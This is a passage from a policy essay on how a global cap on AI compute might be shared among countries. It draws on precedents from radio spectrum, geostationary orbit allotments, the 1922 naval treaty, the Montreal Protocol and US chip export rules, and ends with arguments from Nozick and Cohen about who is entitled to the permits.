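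Equal shares of compute would be more useful than equal shares of radio spectrum. Under the earlier hypothetical cap of 60 million H100-equivalents, each of 8 billion people would get about eleven minutes a day on one H100. That is enough to get many questions answered by an AI model, whereas 0.06 hertz is useless. But large training runs would face the same problem as the AM station. A developer who wanted a thousand H100s for a month would have to buy that month's shares from about 133,000 people.

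Spectrum and compute differ most in what happens without a regulator. When the courts took away Hoover's power to refuse licences in 1926, stations began to drown each other out. This interference was physical and did not depend on any law. AI companies have operated for years without an aggregate cap, and one company's chips do not stop another's from working. Companies may compete for electricity and for the output of chip factories, but one that gets both can compute as much as it likes. A broadcaster who accepts a limit gets a clearer signal in return, but a cap on compute brings no comparable benefit to a company's own machines, so the case for it has to rest on the danger to everyone.

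Radio licences and compute permits affect outsiders in a similar way. Werbach observes that when a government licenses a broadcaster, it also takes something away from everyone else who might have used that frequency. A compute permit would likewise be valuable because the government forbids others to do what the permit holder may do, and the people shut out could ask for something in return, as they did with radio.

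## How are orbital slots shared, and who decides how many there are?

Countries shut out of satellite communications also asked for something in return, and in 1988 governments agreed on a plan that reserves an orbital position and a fixed amount of radio spectrum for almost every country. Most of those countries had no satellite and little prospect of building one. The plan is a useful precedent for dividing compute because the number of positions depends partly on regulators.

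### A ring above the equator

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator takes one day to circle the Earth. If it travels in the direction of the Earth's rotation, it stays above the same point on the ground, so a dish can point at it permanently. This path is the geostationary orbit. In 1945, the writer Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites there could serve nearly the whole world. Balleste notes in *Space Horizons* that the first communications satellite reached the orbit less than twenty years later.

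Every geostationary satellite has to fit into this one ring, which is about 265,000 kilometres around. The satellites need to be spaced apart because of radio interference, not the risk of collision, since 2 degrees along the ring is nearly 1,500 kilometres. A dish on the ground sends most of its signal in one beam, but the beam widens with distance, and some of the signal leaks out at other angles. A neighbouring satellite that receives on the same frequency may pick up a transmission meant for another satellite.

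Larger dishes make narrower beams. Engineers use a rule of thumb:

beam width in degrees ≈ 70 × wavelength ÷ dish diameter

At 6 gigahertz, a common frequency for sending signals up to satellites, the wavelength is 5 centimetres. A one-metre dish therefore makes a beam about 3.5 degrees wide, and a satellite 2 degrees from the target receives a signal roughly 40% as strong as the target's. With a five-metre dish, the beam is 0.7 degrees wide, and that satellite receives well under 1% of the target's signal strength.

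### From 90 positions to 180

If satellites on the same frequencies must be 4 degrees apart, the ring has room for 360 ÷ 4 = 90 positions. At 2 degrees it has room for 180.

In November 1981, the FCC, the American regulator, proposed placing satellites 2 degrees apart, and it adopted that spacing in an order released in August 1983. Until then, satellites had operated 3 to 4 degrees apart, according to the FCC's *Eighth Report and Order and Order on Reconsideration* (2008). *Earth station design considerations for 2 C band satellite spacing* (1983), a paper for cable television engineers, describes a fleet with 4-degree spacing and a stream of new applications. Carrying out the change took more than a decade. In its *Amendment of C-Band Satellite Orbital Spacing Policies* (1992), the FCC still expected to reach 2 degrees only in the mid-1990s.

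The FCC made room for more satellites in orbit largely by regulating equipment on the ground. It set a minimum size for dishes, a maximum power, and limits on how much signal a dish could send out at each angle. In 2008 it let operators use smaller dishes if they reduced their power. Closer spacing therefore had drawbacks, including for people who would have liked a smaller dish or a stronger signal.

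Satellites that use different frequencies can share a position, so even 180 is not a fixed maximum. Physics determines the ring and how radio beams spread, but the number of usable positions also depends on the dishes people build and how much interference they agree to tolerate.

### What Article 44 promises

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates the use of radio across borders. Its constitution is a treaty among more than 190 states. The ITU's *Development and deployment of international public telecommunications via satellite in developing countries* (2023) quotes the main passage of Article 44 of the constitution, which calls radio frequencies and orbits "limited natural resources". States must use them "rationally, efficiently and economically" so that countries can have "equitable access" to them. The article also mentions the special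 needs of developing countries and the geographical situation of particular countries.

Article 44 binds the member states but requires them only to "bear in mind" that these resources are limited and to follow the ITU's detailed rules, the Radio Regulations. It doesn't define equitable access or entitle any country to a particular quantity. In *Regulatory Review*, a 2002 column, the lawyer Oberst calls the phrases "undefined and vague" and says that countries have never stopped debating what they mean for orbital positions.

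Under the article, states should also use as little spectrum as they can and adopt the latest technical advances quickly. This advice makes sense only if better technology lets more users share the resource. So although the treaty calls orbits and frequencies natural, it recognises that engineers can increase what people get out of them.

### The Bogotá Declaration

In 1976 seven equatorial countries claimed parts of the geostationary orbit by calling it a natural resource. Colombia, Ecuador, Congo, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire met in Bogotá, with Brazil as an observer. In *The Bogota Declaration* (1976), they argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, which makes it "a physical fact arising from the nature of our planet" and not part of outer space. They concluded that each country had sovereignty over the segment above its territory.

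The rest of the declaration, reprinted in *SPS International Agreements*, connects this claim to existing law. The ITU's 1973 convention already described the orbit as a limited natural resource, and United Nations resolutions recognised each state's permanent sovereignty over its own natural resources. The declaration also states that the convention's promise of equitable access meant little to countries without the money or technology to launch satellites.

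Other states rejected the claim. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate outer space, and the declaration's signatories tried to avoid this ban by classifying the orbit as a resource instead of a region of space. DJILP's *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit*, a post by a law student, argues that the ban had become part of customary international law, so states could not escape it by reclassifying the orbit. Oberst recounts that when Colombia refused to coordinate a satellite in the early 1980s because of its claim, the United States launched anyway. In 2000 the United Nations committee on outer space endorsed a paper that treated the orbit as part of outer space.

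The argument that gravity gives a country a claim to the orbit was weak in any case. The Earth's gravity also holds the Moon in orbit, but that doesn't make the Moon part of anyone's territory. And the gravity comes from the mass of the whole planet, of which Ecuador is a very small part, so by this argument everyone on Earth would have a claim.

The signatories' grievance was more persuasive than their claim to sovereignty. *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space* (Galeriu, 2018) reports that some scholars suspect the signatories mainly wanted to pressure the countries that were filling the orbit.

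The dispute shows that calling something a natural resource doesn't determine who should have it. The ITU's members used the label to support access for all countries, while the equatorial states used it to support exclusive ownership, much as a country might claim the absorptive capacity of its own forests. The equal-share argument also needs its second premise, that nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else. For the orbit, the ban on appropriation largely established that premise by ruling out territorial claims.

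### First come, first served

The ban didn't stop countries from occupying positions for as long as they liked. For most satellite frequencies, the ITU's rules give priority to whoever files first. A government tells the ITU which position and frequencies its satellite will use. If the satellite might interfere with one that another government filed for earlier, the later applicant has to negotiate with the earlier one, a process called coordination. After that, the ITU enters the satellite's frequencies in an international register, and later applicants have to protect them from interference.

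A government then has seven years from filing to put the frequencies into use, or it risks losing its place. Since 2012 this has meant keeping a suitable satellite at the position for at least 90 days. But no rule requires a country to give up the position when its satellite wears out, so one that arrived early can keep it by replacing each satellite.

This system favours countries that are ready to launch. But a government can file without owning a satellite, and until 1999 filing was free. Governments therefore filed for many "paper satellites", which existed only in the applications.

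In 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, asked for sixteen orbital positions and obtained six, though it had no plans to launch anything. An American businessman set up a company, Tongasat, which rented out some of the positions and auctioned the rest for $2 million a year, according to Galeriu. The satellite operator Intelsat called this financial speculation, and Colombia said it violated equitable access. But Tonga had followed the procedures and seems to have suffered no penalty.

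Tonga's people had as good a claim to the orbit as anyone else, and Tonga made money from it. But the country got its positions by filing early, and other poor countries received none of the rents. If every country had filed for sixteen positions, there would have been about 3,000 claims on the orbit.

By December 2001 the ITU had a backlog of 1,409 satellite filings and a delay of almost three years. It had begun charging fees in 1999, and it also began requiring details of the companies building and launching each satellite. After a review that began in 2009, governments and the ITU removed 145 satellite networks from the register, 45% of those investigated.

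The ITU was reluctant to accuse a government of lying. Iran reported that it had put a satellite into use at 26 degrees east, a position for which France was next in line. The ITU's regulatory board found no evidence that the satellite existed, but it accepted Iran's statement and told the countries involved to coordinate. France eventually received half of the frequencies, and Iran and Saudi Arabia had to work out how to share the other half.

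In 2002 Colombia proposed giving priority to countries that had no satellite networks in the register. Critics replied that investors would not finance a satellite if a newcomer's application could jump ahead of it at any time. Oberst adds that such a priority might violate the Outer Space Treaty, which allows states to use space on a basis of equality and without discrimination. On this view, equality means that the same queue is open to everyone.

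### A position for every state

The 1980s plan reserves positions in advance, so countries don't have to queue for them. In 1979 an ITU conference called for further negotiations to "guarantee in practice for all countries equitable access" to the orbit and its frequencies. The resulting plan, adopted in 1988, is now Appendix 30B of the Radio Regulations. It covers communication between satellites and fixed ground stations in certain bands. In the other bands used for these services, countries still have to file and coordinate.

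The ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* (2020) sets out what each national reservation, called an allotment, contains:

- a nominal position in the geostationary orbit;
- 800 megahertz of bandwidth for sending signals up and the same amount for sending them down;
- a service area that covers the country's own territory.

India and Nauru each get 800 megahertz in each direction, although India has more than 100,000 times as many people. The shares are therefore equal per state rather than per person, though not exactly, because some large countries have several allotments to cover their territory.

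To use its allotment, a government applies to convert it into an assignment, the ITU's term for permission to run a particular station on particular frequencies. If the government doesn't start using the assignment within eight years, the ITU cancels it and restores the allotment. A country can therefore wait for decades, or try and fail, without losing its allotment.

The planners fitted in so many countries by making the service areas small. Eswatini, São Tomé and Príncipe, Romania, Kuwait, Uganda, Denmark and Morocco have allotments within 3 degrees of one another, all on the same frequencies. At the FCC's 2-degree spacing, that stretch of the ring would hold two positions. The plan can hold seven because a satellite beam aimed at Denmark sends little signal to Uganda. If every country had insisted on the right to serve a whole continent, there would have been far fewer positions to share.

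New members can also request an allotment, and the ITU handles their requests before ordinary applications it hasn't yet examined. But any new allotment has to fit around the satellites that others have registered since 1988. ITU (2023) lists fourteen member states without an allotment, most of which joined after the plan was made. Seven of them, including Croatia, Georgia and South Sudan, had applied, and every proposed position conflicted with somebody else's. The other seven, including Estonia, Eritrea and Timor-Leste, had not applied.

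### What the reserved positions have been worth

Few countries have used their allotments. *Spectrum Management / ITU-R*, by Morozova, Bergamasco and colleagues, reports that only about 10 of some 190 were in use around 2021. The ITU's tables for 2023 show that ten states had converted an allotment in the higher of the plan's two frequency ranges, and only four in the lower. Seven of the ten were European, and none was African. Conversion is only a step towards using the position, so some of the ten may not have had a satellite there.

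Part of the reason is that the share suits the satellites of the 1980s. Morozova and colleagues note that a modern satellite can carry much more bandwidth than an allotment provides and can serve a third of the Earth's surface, while an allotment covers one country. A small country would have to pay for a whole satellite and use a fraction of it. Even after an update in 2007, the plan is also based on ground dishes 5.5 metres wide in the lower frequency range and 2.7 metres in the higher. The ITU acknowledges that these are much larger than the dishes commonly used today.

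Countries can keep their allotments and also register additional systems with wider coverage in the same frequencies. By May 2023 the higher range had 126 registered networks, including converted allotments. France and Russia, together with the satellite organisations they file for, accounted for 47. Countries with satellite industries were making far more use of the reserved frequencies than the countries the plan was meant to protect.

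These additional systems can also make a reservation less useful. A government that wants to add one must get the agreement of any country whose allotment the new system would affect. If that country doesn't comment, the applicant can ask the ITU to send a reminder. After 30 more days without an answer, the ITU treats the silence as consent. A telecommunications ministry with a small staff can easily miss such a notice.

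The planners aimed for each country's signal to be at least 21 decibels, or about 125 times, stronger than all the interference combined. Most allotments still meet or come close to this target. But in the higher range, the ITU attributes the deterioration of 23 allotments, ten of them African, to silent consent. In the worst-affected part of Malawi, the calculated interference would be about eight times as strong as the country's own signal.

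A separate plan for broadcasting satellites has deteriorated more widely. In 2019 governments created a special procedure for countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific whose positions had deteriorated most. Of 55 eligible countries, 45 applied for better positions, and 41 had secured them by April 2023. Governments can repair a share after it has lost its value, but these repairs took about three years of negotiation.

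An unused allotment may still be worth having for a country that expects to need a satellite later and doesn't want to depend on a foreign operator. But it is worth less if it is based on outdated equipment, or if a neighbour can weaken it without the holder noticing.

### The dispute over low orbits

No such plan exists for low Earth orbit, where companies now run networks of hundreds or thousands of satellites. Governments file for these constellations on a first-come basis. Since 2019, to keep their full priority, operators have had to deploy 10% of a constellation within two years of the deadline for first use, 50% within five years and all of it within seven. The deadline for first use is seven years after filing, so an operator has up to fourteen years to complete its network.

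Brazil wants to replace this first-come, first-served system. Altagrove's *The president of Brazil's Anatel telecom regulator on changing ITU rules* (2025) reports a December 2025 speech by Carlos Manuel Baigorri, then head of Anatel. He said the system violates the right of all countries to reach orbit, because countries develop at different times and the early ones can take everything. "There is no owner of the orbits," he said, calling them assets of all humankind.

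The communications ministers of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and Russia, had taken a similar position in June. They declared that the rules for geostationary satellites already generally ensure equal access, and that governments could improve the rules for other orbits. The first claim was generous, since few countries use their geostationary allotments.

Baigorri acknowledged that many ITU members disagree with him, and he didn't explain how a new system would work. Brazil also proposes that the ITU take responsibility for the sustainability of space, including debris and collisions. According to Altagrove, ITU officials say the United States, China and Russia don't want it to. Brazil's concerns are likely to come up at the ITU's next world radio conference, in Shanghai in 2027.

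Low orbits are much harder to divide among countries. A geostationary satellite can stay in view of Brazil all day, but one at 550 kilometres circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and passes over Brazil in minutes. Brazil would need many satellites to keep one overhead at all times, and each would spend most of its time above oceans and other countries. Reserving a small constellation for every country would fill the orbits with satellites that were idle most of the time. Governments could instead reserve frequencies, or guarantee each country some capacity on shared constellations, but each country would then have a right to a service rather than a place in orbit.

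### The natural-resource argument and compute

The 1988 plan gives states equal minimum shares of a capacity that depends partly on rules. Article 44 covers both the positions that existed at 4-degree spacing and those that better dishes made possible. Nobody could say which positions were natural and which were created by engineers and regulators, but governments didn't need to know this to divide them. As with the carbon budget, the fact that the total is partly a choice doesn't by itself defeat a claim to equal shares.

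But supporters of equal access to orbits have consistently appealed to something that existed before the rules. The equatorial countries pointed to gravity, Article 44 refers to natural resources, and Baigorri says that the orbits have no owner. The orbits would still exist without regulators, whereas a compute ceiling exists only while a rule imposes it. The orbital precedent therefore supports dividing a quantity that rules help to define, but it doesn't show that people have equal claims when a rule limits the use of privately owned machines.

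A sceptic might say that developing countries got their shares of the orbit more because of their votes than because the orbit was labelled a natural resource. Each ITU member has one vote, most members are developing countries, and the treaty had used that label for years before they obtained a plan. Their voting power could explain how they got their shares without showing whether they were entitled to them. This explanation would be discouraging for countries that want a share of compute, since the United States and China could negotiate a cap between themselves before giving anyone else a vote.

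The countries with satellites also gave up relatively little, because the plan reserved only a basic national service in a few bands and left the rest of the spectrum open to whoever filed first. Dividing all permitted compute equally would require the leading countries to give up much more. A closer equivalent would be to reserve a small amount of compute for every state and auction the rest.

The value of that reserve would depend on its terms. If a country could use its compute permits only in data centres on its own territory, a country without data centres might leave them unused for decades, as most countries have done with their orbital allotments. If it could sell or rent the permits, it could make money from them straight away, as Tonga did from its six positions.

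## How have limits on manufactured goods been divided among states?

Chips are manufactured, unlike radio frequencies and orbits, which existed before anyone regulated them. States have agreed to limit other manufactured goods, including battleships and refrigerants, and the United States has tried to ration AI chips. Each time, some countries got less than others and objected, even though the goods were not a shared natural resource.

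### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop and that each accept a fleet in proportion to its existing one. France and Italy also signed the resulting *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited the total tonnage of each power's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

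The table shows what each power kept in 1922 and the ceiling on its fleet's tonnage once it had replaced those ships. A power could generally replace a ship when it was twenty years old. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the last column gives the number of ships of that size that fit under each ceiling.

| Power | Ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Ceiling (tons) | Full-sized ships |
|---|---|---|---|
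| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 221,170 | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 182,800 | 175,000 | 5 |

The ceilings stayed close to existing strength, but the delegates had to decide which ships counted as existing. Hughes wanted to scrap the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that the Americans considered unfinished. Japan insisted that it was complete and kept it. In return, the United States finished two ships it had planned to scrap, and Britain won the right to build two new ones. A compute cap based on existing chips would similarly require a decision on whether to count chips that companies had ordered but not yet received.

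Existing strength also doesn't explain the two equal pairs in the table. Britain had the larger fleet but accepted equality with the United States, which had the money to outbuild it. Italy asked for equality with France and got it, although France had more ships.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Its naval planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defending fleet. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, which the planners thought Japan could resist, but at 60% it would be 1.67 times as large.

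Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the lower figure. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he thought mutual limits would benefit Japan because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. The United States and Britain also promised not to strengthen their bases across much of the western Pacific.

By 1934 Japan's government wanted the same upper limit for all the major navies. It argued that Japan was a sovereign state with the same right to security as the others, and many Japanese regarded its lower treaty ratio as a national humiliation. The Americans and British replied that equal fleets would not make the countries equally secure. The United States had coasts on two oceans and Britain had an empire to defend, whereas Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific and would be the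 strongest power there.

Japan based its demand for equality on its standing among states, not on any common ownership of battleships, which each country had paid for itself. An equal tonnage per person would have left Japan with less. Its home islands had about half as many people as the United States, so at the American rate per person it would have had roughly 270,000 tons instead of 315,000.

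Japan's claim to parity had some force, because a ceiling on weapons limits a country's ability to defend itself against the other signatories. But if every sovereign state has an equal right to security, and that right requires equal fleets, then Siam was entitled to as many battleships as the United States. Japan wanted parity only among the great naval powers, so it needed a reason other than sovereignty to exclude other states.

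The other powers refused. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty and walked out of further talks in London in January 1936. The tonnage ceilings expired for all five powers at the end of 1936.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once standard in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up and break down the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit the main CFCs and a related group of chemicals, the halons.

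The Montreal Protocol based each industrialised country's limits on what it had produced and consumed in 1986. Each country had to hold its consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to half from mid-1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. The parties weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of halon-1301, a gas for fighting fires, counted as ten tonnes of the most common CFCs. Christoph's risk-weighted permits would similarly give more weight to dangerous training runs.

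As in Washington, the negotiators in Montreal had to decide how to treat unfinished construction. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allowed a country with unfinished factories to add their output to its 1986 figure, provided it completed them by the end of 1990 and its consumption did not exceed 0.5 kilograms per person. This suited the Soviet Union, which had already included new plants in its five-year plan.

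Dividing a limit by past use gives the most to the countries that used the most. Poor countries used very few CFCs, and a limit at their 1986 level would have stopped most of their people from ever owning a refrigerator that ran on them. In the preamble, reprinted in *Montreal Protocol*, the parties acknowledged that "special provision is required to meet the needs of developing countries" for these chemicals.

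The original text of that provision, in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 5*, let a developing country delay each control by ten years "to meet its basic domestic needs". A country qualified if its consumption was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the protocol took effect for it, or fell below that level within the next ten years, and it had to stay below that level to use the delay. After the delay, it had to make cuts from its average consumption in 1995–97 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

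The 0.3 kilograms was therefore a maximum, and nobody was entitled to it. Americans consumed more than a kilogram each in 1986, so after halving their use they could still have consumed roughly twice a developing country's maximum per person. A developing country that reached the maximum would then have had to halve its use to 0.15 kilograms, and one that had stayed at 0.05 would have had to come down to 0.025. The delay gave developing countries time to develop, but the protocol did not aim to narrow the gap in consumption per person.

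Even so, the exception could have let developing countries consume about as much as the whole world did in 1986. They had nearly 4 billion people, who at 0.3 kilograms each would have consumed more than a million tonnes a year. China and India had not joined the treaty, and could have undone it by building refrigerators that used CFCs. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. It began with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, mainly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

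The equal-share argument fits CFCs better than battleships, because limits on CFCs protect a natural good. Nobody made the ozone layer, and it can withstand only so much chlorine. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so one country's past emissions reduce how much others can safely emit. Negotiators could have set a budget for tolerable damage and divided it by population, as Agarwal and Narain would soon propose for greenhouse gases. Instead, they based the limits on past use and made an exception for need. A cap that protects something nobody owns can therefore still leave most of the allowance with the countries that did most of the damage.

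This was easier to accept because the shares were temporary. In 1990 the parties also decided to eliminate CFCs. Refrigerators work just as well with other gases. The parties kept the 0.3-kilogram threshold and the ten-year delay for developing countries, as the amended article on UNEP's website shows, but once everyone had to phase out CFCs, the main dispute was over who would pay for the substitutes. Plan A has no such end point, since its ceilings on compute keep rising, and a country with a small share would have a small share of something increasingly valuable.

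### Ceilings on AI chips

Washington and Montreal produced agreements. The only attempt so far to set numerical ceilings on AI chips for most of the world's countries was a decision by one government. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. It was an export control, a restriction on what companies may sell abroad, and not a cap that states had agreed on. It limited neither the United States nor the world total. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the ceilings in advanced chips of the time:

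- Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy without limit.
- Most other countries could buy up to 50,000 chips each, or 100,000 if their governments signed an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.
- A company in one of those countries that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years.
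- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards a country's ceiling.

China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained under older and much stricter controls.

The legal text set the basic ceiling at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the American government's measure of chip speed. That is about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, regardless of a country's population. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* highlights this "one across-the-board allocation for every country". India could have bought one H100 for every 29,000 people, and Iceland one for every eight. The reserved orbital positions also treat large and small states alike, but they set aside a share for each country, whereas the chip ceilings only limited purchases.

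Chips bought by approved companies did not count towards the uniform national ceiling, so one such company could have imported more than six times as many as the rest of its country. Officials chose the company limit so that the largest cluster a company could build would stay about a year behind what the most advanced models would need. They worked backwards from the lead they wanted to preserve rather than trying to make countries equal, much as the naval powers had started from the ratio between their fleets.

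The chip industry immediately criticized the rule. Mobile World Live's *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs* reports that John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" and of a rushed process with no real consultation. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, had warned that such a rule would threaten economic growth. China's commerce ministry objected that the rule would obstruct other countries' normal trade with China.

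Nvidia's opposition makes it harder to defend the ceilings by saying that Americans made the chips. If making something gives its maker a special claim to it, the maker can use that claim to sell to anyone who pays. In addition, TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan with Dutch machines, and the American government restricted the chips partly because their makers had used American technology.

Foreign governments objected instead to being ranked below others, as Japan had in 1934, although they had no treaty to leave. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the exempt list, so Poland and Portugal faced ceilings that Germany and Spain did not. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said the ceilings had caused diplomatic tension with partners relegated to "second-tier" status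 and had stifled American innovation, according to *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025).

Companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal rescission took another eighteen months, so the ceilings remained in the regulations until then but never limited a sale.

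### What replaced the ceilings

The older controls stayed in force throughout. Exporters of advanced chips already needed licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and tied the number allowed to American sales. Until then, officials refused by default to license sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they consider each application individually. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received. If Nvidia had delivered 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could ship at most 200,000 to China and Macau. The exporter must also certify that these sales will not delay any American order.

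This ratio is stricter than Japan's 60%, and China didn't negotiate it. It applies to each product separately and leaves China free to make its own chips, so it doesn't set the ratio between the two countries' total compute.

BIS released the replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally import. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China or other countries under arms embargoes access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s.

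Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list, with an exception for transactions between approved companies. Officials decide each case separately and set no numerical ceiling for any country.

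Companies with headquarters in the United States can still bring chips into the five countries without a licence if they file monthly reports. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes the result as a two-tier market, in which Amazon can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can. Singapore's government responded by asking how its own companies could get trusted access. A country's ceiling under the Diffusion Rule depended mainly on its relations with Washington, whereas the new rule can set different limits for companies in the same country depending on where their headquarters are.

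### Status, need and development

Countries can evidently demand equal or better treatment without showing that they own part of a commons. Japan and the second-tier chip buyers appealed to their status as states, and developing countries appealed to their basic needs and their right to catch up. Countries could make any of these arguments about compute, but the arguments support very different divisions.

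The argument from status supports giving every state the same amount. If governments divided the earlier hypothetical cap of 60 million H100-equivalents equally among 193 countries, each would get about 311,000. Nauru would have more than twenty for each inhabitant, and India would have one for every 4,700 people. Large countries would never agree to this, so in practice the argument mostly helps states already close to the top, as it helped Italy against France.

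An argument from need would support guaranteeing each country enough compute for particular purposes, such as running its hospitals, but would provide no basis for dividing the rest. The argument is also weaker if a country can meet the need by buying AI services from abroad.

A country's need to develop is a reason to give it more time to comply, but extra time is harder to grant for AI than it was for CFCs. The ozone layer could withstand ten more years of CFCs from poor countries' refrigerators while rich countries cut back. If a treaty exempted every developing country from the compute cap for ten years, as long as it had less than one H100-equivalent per thousand people, India could build up to about 1.45 million H100-equivalents outside the cap. If the cap is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous system, a single exempt country could defeat it in much less than ten years.

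Most of the countries whose claims succeeded could have made the limit fail. The United States could have outbuilt Britain, and China and India could have filled their cities with CFC refrigerators. The American chip industry likewise argued against the Diffusion Rule on the grounds that second-tier countries might buy from someone else. A country with no chip factories and little money cannot make such a threat, so its claim has to rest on principle, perhaps on the fact that a cap would forbid its people to do something they could otherwise do.

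China would be in a much stronger position than Japan was to demand a larger share. Plan A's split gives China 57% of the American allowance. Japan accepted 60% in 1922 and was demanding parity twelve years later. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could ask for more than parity on the basis of population, which Japan could not.

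## If the cap creates the scarcity, can there still be an equal claim to the permits?

A country too weak to break a compute cap has to argue for its share on principle. It can't claim the chips as a natural commons, because people made them. But it may still have a claim to the permits, because their value comes from the cap rather than from making anything.

Suppose governments tightened the earlier hypothetical cap from 60 million H100-equivalents to 40 million, and the price of a chip with its permit rose from $50,000 to $80,000. The chip would still cost $30,000 to make and supply, including a normal profit for every company in the supply chain. The other $50,000 would be scarcity rent, which no chip maker would have produced, because the same chip would sell for $30,000 without the cap.

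The 40 million permits would be worth $2 trillion, or $250 for each of the world's 8 billion people. Somebody gets that money however governments hand out the permits. If chip makers received them free, they would still charge $80,000, because a maker that charged less would earn more by selling its permit for $50,000. Dallas Burtraw, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, describes the same effect for carbon in the Resources interview *Putting a Price on Carbon*. He says that firms that get free emission permits still pass on their value in higher prices, and that this has already produced windfall profits in Europe.

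The split between $30,000 and $50,000 assumes that chip makers compete. If one company designed all the chips, it could raise its price to nearly $80,000, and the permits would be worth almost nothing. Nvidia designs most AI chips today, so much of the rent might go to Nvidia rather than to the people who held equal permits. Nvidia would get that rent because of its market power, not because it had done any extra work.

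### Manna and manufactured goods

The best-known argument against equal shares of things people have made comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. People are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received from someone entitled to it, and past injustices need correcting. He finds it implausible that how things are produced should have no effect on who ought to have them.

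Nozick was mainly attacking John Rawls's view that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Machado's *Does ‘manna from heaven’ matter for theories of justice?* quotes Nozick's concession that this view would be plausible "if things fell from heaven like manna", the food that God sends the Israelites in the Bible. But people make things, and Nozick holds that "things come into the world already attached to people having entitlements over them".

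This fits chips well, because engineers designed them, investors paid for the factories, and customers often sign contracts before production starts. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, replies that people don't create anything from nothing, so every private possession contains something that once belonged to nobody. That is true of the silicon in a chip, but it supports at most a payment for the silicon, just as it supported at most a payment for the water that cools a data centre.

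Nobody manufactures permits, and nobody owns them yet on the day a cap takes effect. In this respect they look more like manna than like chips, and Machado reports that Cohen thought justice required dividing manna strictly equally.

But manna adds to what people have. If it falls on a village and the villagers can't agree how to share it, they are no worse off than before. Permits are not new wealth in this sense, because a cap adds no chips. In the example, industry would have sold 100 million chips without a cap and now sells 40 million. The $2 trillion for permits comes from buyers who would otherwise have paid $30,000 a chip and kept the difference. Other buyers go without, and if willingness to pay changes steadily between the prices given, they lose about $1.1 trillion in benefits. The cap's safety benefits may be worth far more than that.

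A follower of Nozick could therefore say that there is no windfall to share. If a council bans fishing in a lake where anyone could fish and then issues forty licences, the licences only return part of a freedom that the council took away, so the people who lost that freedom should have first claim to them.

The cap took away everyone's right to own as many chips as they could buy. Before the cap, a schoolteacher in Lagos might have had the same legal right as Microsoft to own ten thousand chips, although only Microsoft could afford them. Libertarians usually insist that being poor doesn't diminish a person's rights. If so, the teacher and Microsoft lost the same right, and dividing the permits equally would be a natural way to make up for the loss. Microsoft's better argument is that it lost more in practice, but that supports a claim to compensation and doesn't show that Microsoft owns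 the permits.

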